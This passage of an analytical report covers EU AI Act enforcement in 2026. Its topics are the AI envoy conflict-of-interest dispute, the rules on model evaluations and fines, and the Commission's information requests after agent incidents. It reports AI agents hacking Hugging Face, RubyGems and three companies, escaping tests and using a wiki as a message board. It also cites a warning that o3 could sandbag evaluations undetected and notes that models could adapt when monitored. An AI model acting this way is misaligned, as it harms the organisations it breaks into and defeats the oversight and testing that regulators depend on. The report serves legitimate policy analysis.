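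Snabe chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens. In a letter of 10 June, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), four campaign groups asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to cancel the appointment. The other three were Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU. They listed these interests:

- Siemens, which spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, had pressed the EU to take AI in sectors with their own product rules out of the AI Act.
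- Snabe owned shares worth more than $4 million in C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses.
- He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies data centres with on-site power, and owned a significant amount of its securities.
- He was on the board of Temasek, an investment company with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba.

The groups cited the Commission's rules, which require each commissioner to ensure that a special adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the advisory duties. They argued that no safeguards could be enough in this case. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that 41 centre-left MEPs, led by Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish the envoy's mandate, the selection procedure, his declaration of interests and its full assessment of conflicts of interest.

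The Commission answered that the position is unpaid and ends on 31 March 2027. According to Bertuzzi, Snabe also agreed to put his advisory board seats at Google Cloud and C3.ai on hold until then. The Commission did not consider his role at Siemens a conflict of interest. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the envoy was there to promote innovation, which he said belongs alongside regulation. Another spokesperson, Balázs Ujvári, mentioned "specific safeguards" for after Snabe leaves the post, when he may return to industry, but did not explain them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

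Part of this defence is reasonable. An adviser on how factories can use AI should know how factories work, and a person with that experience will usually have ties to industry. Snabe also cannot open or close a case against a model provider. The defence is weaker on his financial interests, because suspending a seat on an advisory board does not affect any shares he holds, and he can take the seat back in April 2027. His public role and outside interests overlap most at Bloom Energy, because the envoy is supposed to advise on data centres and the company sells power to them. The four groups pointed out that the Commission had not said whether he would leave the Bloom Energy board or suspend his position at Temasek.

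Under the panel's rules, Snabe would probably have had to give up several positions before applying. Google is a provider of general-purpose models, and Siemens sells AI systems. A stricter test for panel members makes sense because they can influence a formal case against a company. But an envoy with direct access to the president may have more influence on the next law than any one of the panel's 60 members has on enforcement.

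The Commission had still not replied to the four groups when the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026). At that point, Anjinho asked the Commission only to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026).

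The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations and its Rules* (2026), a case page dated 12 November, concerns a complaint by four civil society organisations about the alleged conflict of interest in the appointment. The Ombudsman's office files the case under conflicts of interest and a lack of proactive transparency.

As Bertuzzi recalls, the Ombudsman concluded in 2015 that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about a conflict of interest when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser to its then president, Jean-Claude Juncker. A similar finding now would not oblige the Commission to remove Snabe, whose mandate may in any case end before a full inquiry does.

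## July 2026: the procedural rules for model evaluations and fines

As well as advising, members of the scientific panel can test a company's model on the Commission's behalf if it appoints them, and their findings may contribute to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The AI Act required the Commission to write such rules, and it adopted them on 20 July 2026. It had published a draft on 12 March, taken comments until 9 April and planned to finish by the end of June. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation took effect, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

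Suppose the AI Office suspects a provider of understating how well its most capable model can carry out cyberattacks. The Office has asked for the provider's test results and still has doubts after seeing the response. The regulation sets out what can happen next.

### Access to the model

The Commission first adopts a decision requesting access to the model. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These matter because a test of cyberattack skills may take thousands of runs, and a provider could obstruct it with a slow connection without refusing access. Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

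The regulation lists several levels of access. It does not explain their uses, but testers could typically do the following with each.

| Access to | What testers could do |
|---|---|
| The programming interface (API) | Send the model tasks and read its answers, as a paying customer does |
| Source code | Study the software around the model, including its filters |
| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it to see what its safeguards were holding back |
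| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the model runs and how well the provider protects it |
| System state | Inspect and change what the model is working with in the middle of a task |
| Whatever the provider's own staff can use | Work with internal tools and unreleased versions |

In the cyberattack example, the API would show whether the released model refuses to write malicious code, but not reliably what the model could do if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

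The technology industry association CCIA wanted evaluators to prefer API access and use deeper access only as a last resort, because source code and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) calls staff-level access a "dangerous precedent". According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that staff access differs from company to company, so the standard would be stricter for some providers than for others. AI & Partners proposed limiting access to what is necessary and proportionate.

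The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which partly addresses this. But it also lets the Commission ask for more access than the provider's staff have, since access "may include but is not limited to" the levels staff have.

The case for deep access is based on the experience of outside testers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model by the evaluator METR. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to two versions of a model, one with its safety measures and one without. The final text does not mention versions, although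 staff-level access would normally include both.

A provider that considers the request excessive has few ways to resist it. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. It can also go to court, since the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. But a legal challenge does not normally suspend a Commission decision, so the provider would have to give access to its model in the meantime or persuade the judges to grant a temporary stay.

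The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that logged the testers' prompts would learn what the Commission suspects and how it tests for it. Uuk supports the power because a provider could otherwise monitor the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them.

CCIA Europe replied that security staff rely on logs to notice intruders, and that the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against cyberattack. This objection is strongest where testers can access the weights, because a thief who took over a tester's account would be hard to catch if nobody recorded what testers did. CCIA suggested keeping the logs and testing in a controlled environment under a promise of confidentiality. The Commission could instead keep the log, which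 the regulation does not prevent.

### Who does the testing

If the Commission leaves the evaluation to independent experts, it has four ways to find them:

- an open call with published selection criteria;
- a standing list drawn up after such a call, from which it can pick people without a further procedure;
- direct appointment of members of the scientific panel;
- the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

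Direct appointment is the fastest route for a first case, because the scientific panel already exists and the Commission has checked its members. CCIA Europe opposed it, arguing that the panel's job is to warn and advise and that the AI Act does not task it with evaluating models. This is true of the panel as a body, but the European Commission's *Article 92* expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "including from the scientific panel".

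CCIA's worry about impartiality is more serious. Panel members who voted for a qualified alert about a model might want the tests to prove them right. The Commission could choose testers from the other members, but they would be a minority of the panel, and perhaps only a few would know how to test a model for cyberattack skills.

All evaluators must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with others, has evaluated models for the Commission before, or has had a contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. A testing company that OpenAI paid eight months ago might still evaluate a Google model if the Commission decided that the contract did not compromise the company's independence. Each expert must also file the same kind of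 declaration of interests as a panel member, but the regulation does not require the Commission to publish it.

Uuk finds this weak compared with the rules at other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and it publishes their declarations. Uuk also wanted the rules to cover research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, and to bar evaluators from joining a provider for a year after their appointment. Otherwise an evaluator might write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

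Uuk, however, proposed a softer rule on past ties than the Commission's for the first two years. It would let people move straight from a provider to evaluating models until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. This would increase the supply of testers quickly, but the first evaluations might depend on people who had only just left the companies under investigation.

The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) strongly supported the provisions on experts. Its members' clients, such as insurers, build general-purpose models into their pricing and underwriting, so they depend on tests they cannot run themselves.

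Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has or can use proper information security procedures. The expert must maintain these procedures throughout the appointment and has a duty of professional secrecy. CCIA wanted the Commission to verify security as a strict condition. The final wording does not require this, but the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

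A provider can submit "reasoned observations" against an expert, for instance if it knows that the expert has worked for a competitor. The provider cannot veto the appointment, and its observations do not automatically pause the testing. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is hard to prove for a company that cannot see the expert's contracts. The clause mistakenly refers to paragraph 4 instead of paragraph 5, but this is unlikely to matter because only paragraph 5 mentions observations from providers.

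### Interim measures

Suppose the testers find that the model can break into well-protected networks, and the provider plans to release it next week. The Commission can order interim measures, such as preventing the provider from making the model available, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

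The clause on interim measures is the most legally doubtful part of the regulation. The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but its articles on models do not mention interim measures. CCIA Europe argued that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, and asked the Commission to delete the clause or at least guarantee the provider a hearing. It also warned that an interim order could disrupt many products built on the model and might be unworkable for open models.

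CCIA has a good case on the legal basis. The Act required the Commission to write rules on evaluations and on "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and an order that keeps a model off the market falls under neither. By contrast, the Digital Services Act provides for interim measures in the law itself and requires each measure to have an end date. The new regulation does not require one. The Commission could answer that it may already request the restriction of a model under Article 93, so the regulation only adds a procedure for emergencies. No court has ruled on the question.

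CCIA's concern about the hearing is weaker because Article 94 of the Act already gives model providers the right to be heard, although in urgent cases the hearing may come after the measure takes effect.

Uuk supports the power because a failure in one model can spread quickly to the products that depend on it. But Uuk calls it arbitrary to limit the power to the period before proceedings open, since a danger may appear in the middle of a long investigation. Uuk also wants the text to state clearly that the power covers models already on the market.

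The penalty for ignoring an order is also uncertain. *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" as a ground for a fine, but it does not list interim measures. To be sure it could punish a refusal, the European Commission would have to make a request under Article 93 as well, or prove the underlying infringement.

### The provider's defence

The Commission can investigate without opening proceedings. When it is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and must then send the provider its preliminary findings. In the example, the findings might be that the provider failed to assess the risk of cyberattacks properly and gave misleading answers about its tests.

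The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission sets the exact deadline, can extend it for good reason and may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with no more than 4,700 characters on a page. The maximum is therefore 235,000 characters, roughly the length of a short book. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards the limit. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

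The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. Unless the Commission extends the deadline, the provider may have to read the file and write its reply within the same three weeks. Access works on two levels:

1. The provider itself receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.
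2. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents on the file without redactions. They cannot be employees of the provider, and they cannot pass on what they read to anyone who has not signed the same terms.

The second level protects other companies. The file might contain a competitor's account of a similar weakness in its own model, or a complaint from a firm that built a product on the suspect model. The provider's outside expert could read the competitor's account in full but could not discuss it with the provider's engineers, who may be best able to spot a mistake in it. The advisers have one week to ask for a version the provider may see. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when the provider could not properly defend itself without the document.

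If an adviser takes a job with the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. CCIA Europe still considered the protection too weak and wanted to limit access to people with a need to know.

Neither the provider nor its advisers have a right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. This could keep the panel's discussion of an alert secret, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

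The rules give complainants less protection. Uuk warned that a downstream provider could face worse access or higher prices in retaliation, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final text has no such rule. It also treats anyone who volunteers documents as having agreed that the accused provider may access them under the procedure above. A complainant can ask the Commission to protect its business secrets and other confidential information, but it cannot be sure in advance that its name will count as confidential.

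### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that provider first.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks binding commitments, the measures it took do not work, the Commission relied on false or incomplete information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

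The AI Act does not address reopening a case after a provider breaks a commitment, and the clause fills that gap. But breaking a commitment is still not in itself a ground for a fine, so to impose one the Commission would have to prove the original infringement or another breach. Even after the Commission closes a case, the provider cannot be sure the matter is over, especially since a model's risks can change when users find new ways to apply it.

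### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start on the day it stops. Any action the Commission takes for its investigation or proceedings restarts the five years. The regulation's examples are requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Even with restarts, the total cannot exceed ten years.

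Suppose that the provider's failure to assess cyberattack risks ended on 1 October 2026.

| Date | What happens | The Commission can fine until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | The conduct ends | October 2031 |
| March 2028 | The Commission requests information | March 2033 |
| February 2033 | The Commission requests access to the model | October 2036 |

The last request would have extended the period to February 2038, but the ten-year limit ends it earlier. Time in court does not count toward that limit, so a two-year legal challenge to the Commission's decision would move it to October 2038.

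CCIA Europe wanted a closed list of the actions that restart the period. It also argued that these actions should only pause it, and that the ten-year limit should be absolute. Uuk defended the rules as consistent with EU competition law and necessary for complex investigations. Ten years is long in a field where companies replace their models within months. By 2036, the staff who tested the model in the example may have left, and the provider may no longer be able to run it. But the Commission may take several years to discover a problem, so a shorter limit would reward a company for hiding one.

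It is unclear whether the AI Office's informal talks with a provider restart the five-year limitation period. The regulation does not mention technical compliance dialogues, but the phrase "any action" for the purpose of an investigation is broad enough for the Commission to argue that it covers them. The provider would reply that the talks were routine monitoring. The Commission can avoid this dispute by sending a formal request before the period ends.

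Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each step to enforce payment restarts that period, and there is no limit on the total time.

The limitation rules also refer to periodic penalty payments, which are daily charges. Article 101 gives the Commission no clear power to impose these on model providers, so the references have no effect for them. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the regulation. The Commission did not, and probably could not have, because creating a new kind of penalty is up to the Parliament and the Council. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* lists seven purposes for which the Office can impose such payments, such as making a company answer a request for information.

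### What changed after the consultation

The comments led to several changes in the provider's favour and a few on the evaluators' independence.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Provider's logging of the Commission's access | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Period for checking evaluators' contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
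| Evaluators' declarations of interests | Not required | Required, but no duty to publish |
| Provider's objections to an evaluator | No formal right | Reasoned observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time", with examples | Same power, without "at any time" |
| Interim measures before proceedings | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum length of the reply | 50 pages | 50 pages |

The Commission partly met CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases. It did not adopt CCIA's proposals to allow waivers of the page limit and to restrict reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The Commission conceded very little on its main powers, including deep access to models.

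Civil society groups obtained the declarations of interests but almost nothing on opening the process to the public. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, and to let researchers and campaign groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final text includes neither measure. It also does not require the Commission to announce that it has started an evaluation, opened proceedings or imposed a fine. The Act provides only for information on fines to go to the AI Board "as appropriate".

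As with a closed alert, the case for secrecy is much weaker once an evaluation is over. Under the present rules, downstream providers may never learn that the Commission tested a model they rely on. A summary published after the evaluation would show them whether the model had passed and let other experts check the methods.

### The autumn draft for AI systems

The July regulation covers only models. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a separate draft for AI systems that it alone supervises, such as ChatGPT. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ten-page draft, which covers access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. Companies would again see the full file only through outside advisers. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a limit of ten years.

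The Parliament and the Council wrote the five-year period into Article 75c and left the Commission to define what interrupts it. This gives the period a firmer legal basis than it has in the rules for general-purpose models, where the Commission chose the length.

A company such as OpenAI would be subject to both sets of rules. If the AI Office suspected that OpenAI had neglected the risks of a GPT model and broken the rules for ChatGPT, the Office would have to follow the July regulation for the model and the new one for the chatbot. The two cases could have separate files and deadlines, even if the same staff at the company had to respond in both. The July regulation does allow the company's advisers to use documents from the model case in related proceedings under the AI Act.

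Comments on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year. It was still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported it but again asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

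## August to December 2026: the first use of the powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. By early December it had used only the mildest of them, the request for information. It had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the AI Act and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked other organisations. It was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies.

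### The incidents of the summer

In an AI agent, a model carries out a task in many steps with little human help. Several incidents with such agents came to light around the time the powers began:

- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).
- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.
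- On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.
- On 11 September researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May.

The two September dates come from *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

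On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the July incidents before making them public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to a Reuters report that Euronext carried.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who founded Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv about the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, when Virkkunen wrote that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,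 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)).

The requests covered two areas. On safety and security, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the physical infrastructure behind it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. On copyright and transparency, it asked how companies comply with EU copyright law and followed up on missing summaries of training content.

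Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv gives the same number for the copyright questions alone and does not say how many companies had to answer the security questions. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The accounts are consistent if every recipient got questions on the general duties and only the developers of the most advanced models got the rest, but the Commission has not published a breakdown.

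The main targets were companies that had not been talking to the AI Office. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. Some other providers received none because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with them. The code of practice lists 22 signatories, so even if all of them received requests, at least nine recipients had not signed it.

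This was a sensible way to deal with missing paperwork, because anyone can see whether a training summary exists. A missing summary does not prove a breach, however, since providers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. The selection was an odd response to the hacking incidents, because if the Commission spared companies it was already talking to, it was likely to spare the two whose agents had just attacked other organisations.

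### What "simple request" means

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This is a technical term in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, and the Commission can fine it only if it answers with wrong or misleading information. To compel an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision.

The AI Act does not make this distinction. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told Stan that refusing any information request "is finable on its own". "Simple" can therefore describe the form of the letter, but a company that treated the request as optional would be taking a considerable risk.

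Euractiv describes a gentler sequence, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and the company faces a fine only after that. The Act does not require the second request, but sending one would help the Commission prove that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, which it has to do. A company that ignored a letter titled "simple request" could plausibly claim that it had confused the AI Act with competition law, but that claim would be hard to believe after a reminder.

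### When OpenAI and Anthropic were formally questioned

The Commission's statements on this point do not fit together easily.

In August Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. In early September the Commission still would not identify any recipient. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report of 3 September, describes the Commission's recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic over cybersecurity as separate from the requests. Cornelißen wrote on 13 September that the Commission had said it was in close contact with both companies, but had not said whether either had received a formal request.

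Virkkunen named the companies in October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and had sent binding requests to several Chinese companies. dpa's own report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), is dated 9 October. Virkkunen repeated the statement at a summit in Dublin and listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, which are also the subjects of the August requests.

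Other accounts point to a separate, later request about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites Bloomberg as dating the requests to October. The Commission's report on the scientific panel also says that panel members contributed questions for requests to the two companies after their meeting on 9 October.

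So at least some of the questions date from after 9 October, yet on that day Virkkunen was already speaking of a demand the Commission had made. OpenAI and Anthropic may have received the general letter in August and questions about the incidents in October. Or they may have received nothing formal until October, and Virkkunen may have used the language of the August round to describe a request that was just going out. The Commission has not published the dates, and either version is compatible with its position in September, when it neither confirmed nor denied a request.

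If the second version is correct, the Commission relied for more than two months on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell it, although it had been able to compel answers since 2 August.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies for additional information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a further request or the October one reported with a later date.

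### When an incident report is due

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, is more precise. Its deadlines for a first report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
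|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory that missed one of these deadlines by weeks would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay, even though the deadlines are not legally binding.

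It is unclear whether OpenAI met these deadlines. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki in Graz, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. If OpenAI filed the report only around that date, it missed the five-day deadline and probably the 15-day one. If it filed in August without telling the public, it may have done everything the law requires, because the Act obliges providers to inform the AI Office, not the public.

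OpenAI could also argue that no report was due. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it causes one of the harms in the Act's definition, and agents that leave messages on a wiki may not have caused any of them. If so, the company's report was voluntary. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition better, as a cybersecurity breach that may have seriously harmed property. OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before 21 July, but without the date it discovered the breach, this does not show that the report was on time.

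The RubyGems case may be the most awkward. The researchers published four months after the attack. If OpenAI knew in May what its agents had done, and the attack was serious enough to require a report, OpenAI's report was due that month.

OpenAI publicly defended itself by saying that the technology industry has no established standard for how companies should disclose such behaviour during training, evaluation or use, PYMNTS reports. This is a fair point about public disclosure and about odd behaviour that harms nobody, but it is a poor answer to the AI Office, because the duty to report serious incidents had applied for more than a year and OpenAI had signed a code that set deadlines.

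Regnier also suggested that the Commission cares about what incident reports contain as well as when they are submitted. He said the reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The incidents at Hugging Face and the three companies happened during tests. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. If the exemption applies, OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no duty under the Act to prevent or report the incidents.

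Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

The Commission has made most of the public case for the opposite view. A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes "and then it has an impact on the EU market". The official counted the Hugging Face incident as such a case because it also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to that of a virus from a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether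 the Act covers escaped models as an open question.

The comparison with a virus explains why somebody ought to be responsible, but it does not rebut Scannell's argument. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but the exemption ends when the provider places the model on the market, which means supplying it to others in the course of business. A model that breaks out of a test has affected the market without anyone supplying it.

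The Commission could make better arguments. One relies on Article 55, whose duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers a model's development. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty would have little effect on development if the exemption covered everything that happens during it. But the duty applies to a model's provider, and OpenAI could reply that it becomes the provider only when it releases the model, and must answer for earlier risks only from then on.

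OpenAI's duties therefore depend largely on which models were involved. Faegre Drinker identifies the two models in the Hugging Face incident as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. This wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available, although the Euronews report places the incidents before the models' release in the EU. If customers in the EU could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had all the duties of a provider for it, and testing it further would not suspend them. Scannell's objection would then apply only to the unreleased model.

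The Commission's guidelines might cover even an unreleased model, because they treat some internal use as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The companies would answer that a test is not the kind of internal use the Commission meant, and that guidelines cannot extend the law.

Finally, the exemption may not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks real servers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accident during a simulated test is hard to fit into that definition.

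OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the two main incidents in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August. A company could argue that a fine for conduct that ended before that date would be retroactive. That argument would not help a provider whose risk assessment remained inadequate afterwards, or one that gave the Commission misleading answers in the autumn.

The Commission's case would thus be strongest if it concerned a released model and a failure that continued into August, and weakest if it rested entirely on the escape of an unreleased model. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it can do so only if a company challenges a Commission decision. If the court sided with Scannell, a developer could test its most dangerous models indefinitely without coming under the Act, provided it did not release them.

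### The threat of a recall and what has followed

At a press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

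Regnier described powers in the Act but did not announce that the Commission would use them. The threat of a recall also makes more sense for a released model with the same weakness than for one that was never released, since there would be nothing to recall.

In October Virkkunen told dpa that a company should not place a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. She also suspected that some such warnings were marketing.

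By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies. Press reports sometimes suggested that more had happened. For example, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Office as investigating the two companies in October, when it had not opened formal proceedings.

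The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Stan reports that Anthropic had agreed in June to share Mythos after months of requests from the EU. ENISA's tests are not evaluations under the AI Act, and ENISA cannot fine a company that withdraws its access. The AI Office was still preparing its own evaluations under the Act. It had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support them, and it sought experts through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on how to evaluate models with systemic risk.

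Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The companies would then have at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, so a fine in 2026 is practically impossible. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests a much longer wait. The Commission sent X its first request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025.

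In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. This second demand is more useful, because only OpenAI and Anthropic can currently answer the questions the Commission asked them, such as how many incidents there were.

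The Commission faces political pressure not to pursue these cases. Stan writes that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act. The first two companies likely to face proceedings under the AI Act are also American. Nothing in the public record shows that the pressure has slowed the cases, and the preparations Bloomberg describes suggest that it has not stopped them.

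### Channels for complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission learned of the July incidents from the companies themselves, and researchers made the RubyGems attack public. The scientific panel's members told Virkkunen in October that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. The AI Office now has three channels through which others can alert it, as Mätzler reports:

- A complaint tool is open to people outside the companies. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) describes a confidential way for users to report suspected violations.
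- A whistleblower tool lets a provider's employees report in confidence.
- A reporting channel serves downstream providers.

Private citizens can use the complaint tool to complain directly to the Commission, a route the Act does not clearly provide, but they cannot require the Commission to make a decision.

Whistleblowers could be more valuable, because they may know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing people for reporting. An engineer in Paris or Dublin could rely on it in a national court. An engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant testing takes place, would find it much harder to use EU law against an American employer, and would depend mostly on the reporting channel's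 confidentiality for protection.

### What the public can see of the requests

Outsiders know the subjects of the questions and little else.

| | Requests of 24 August | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
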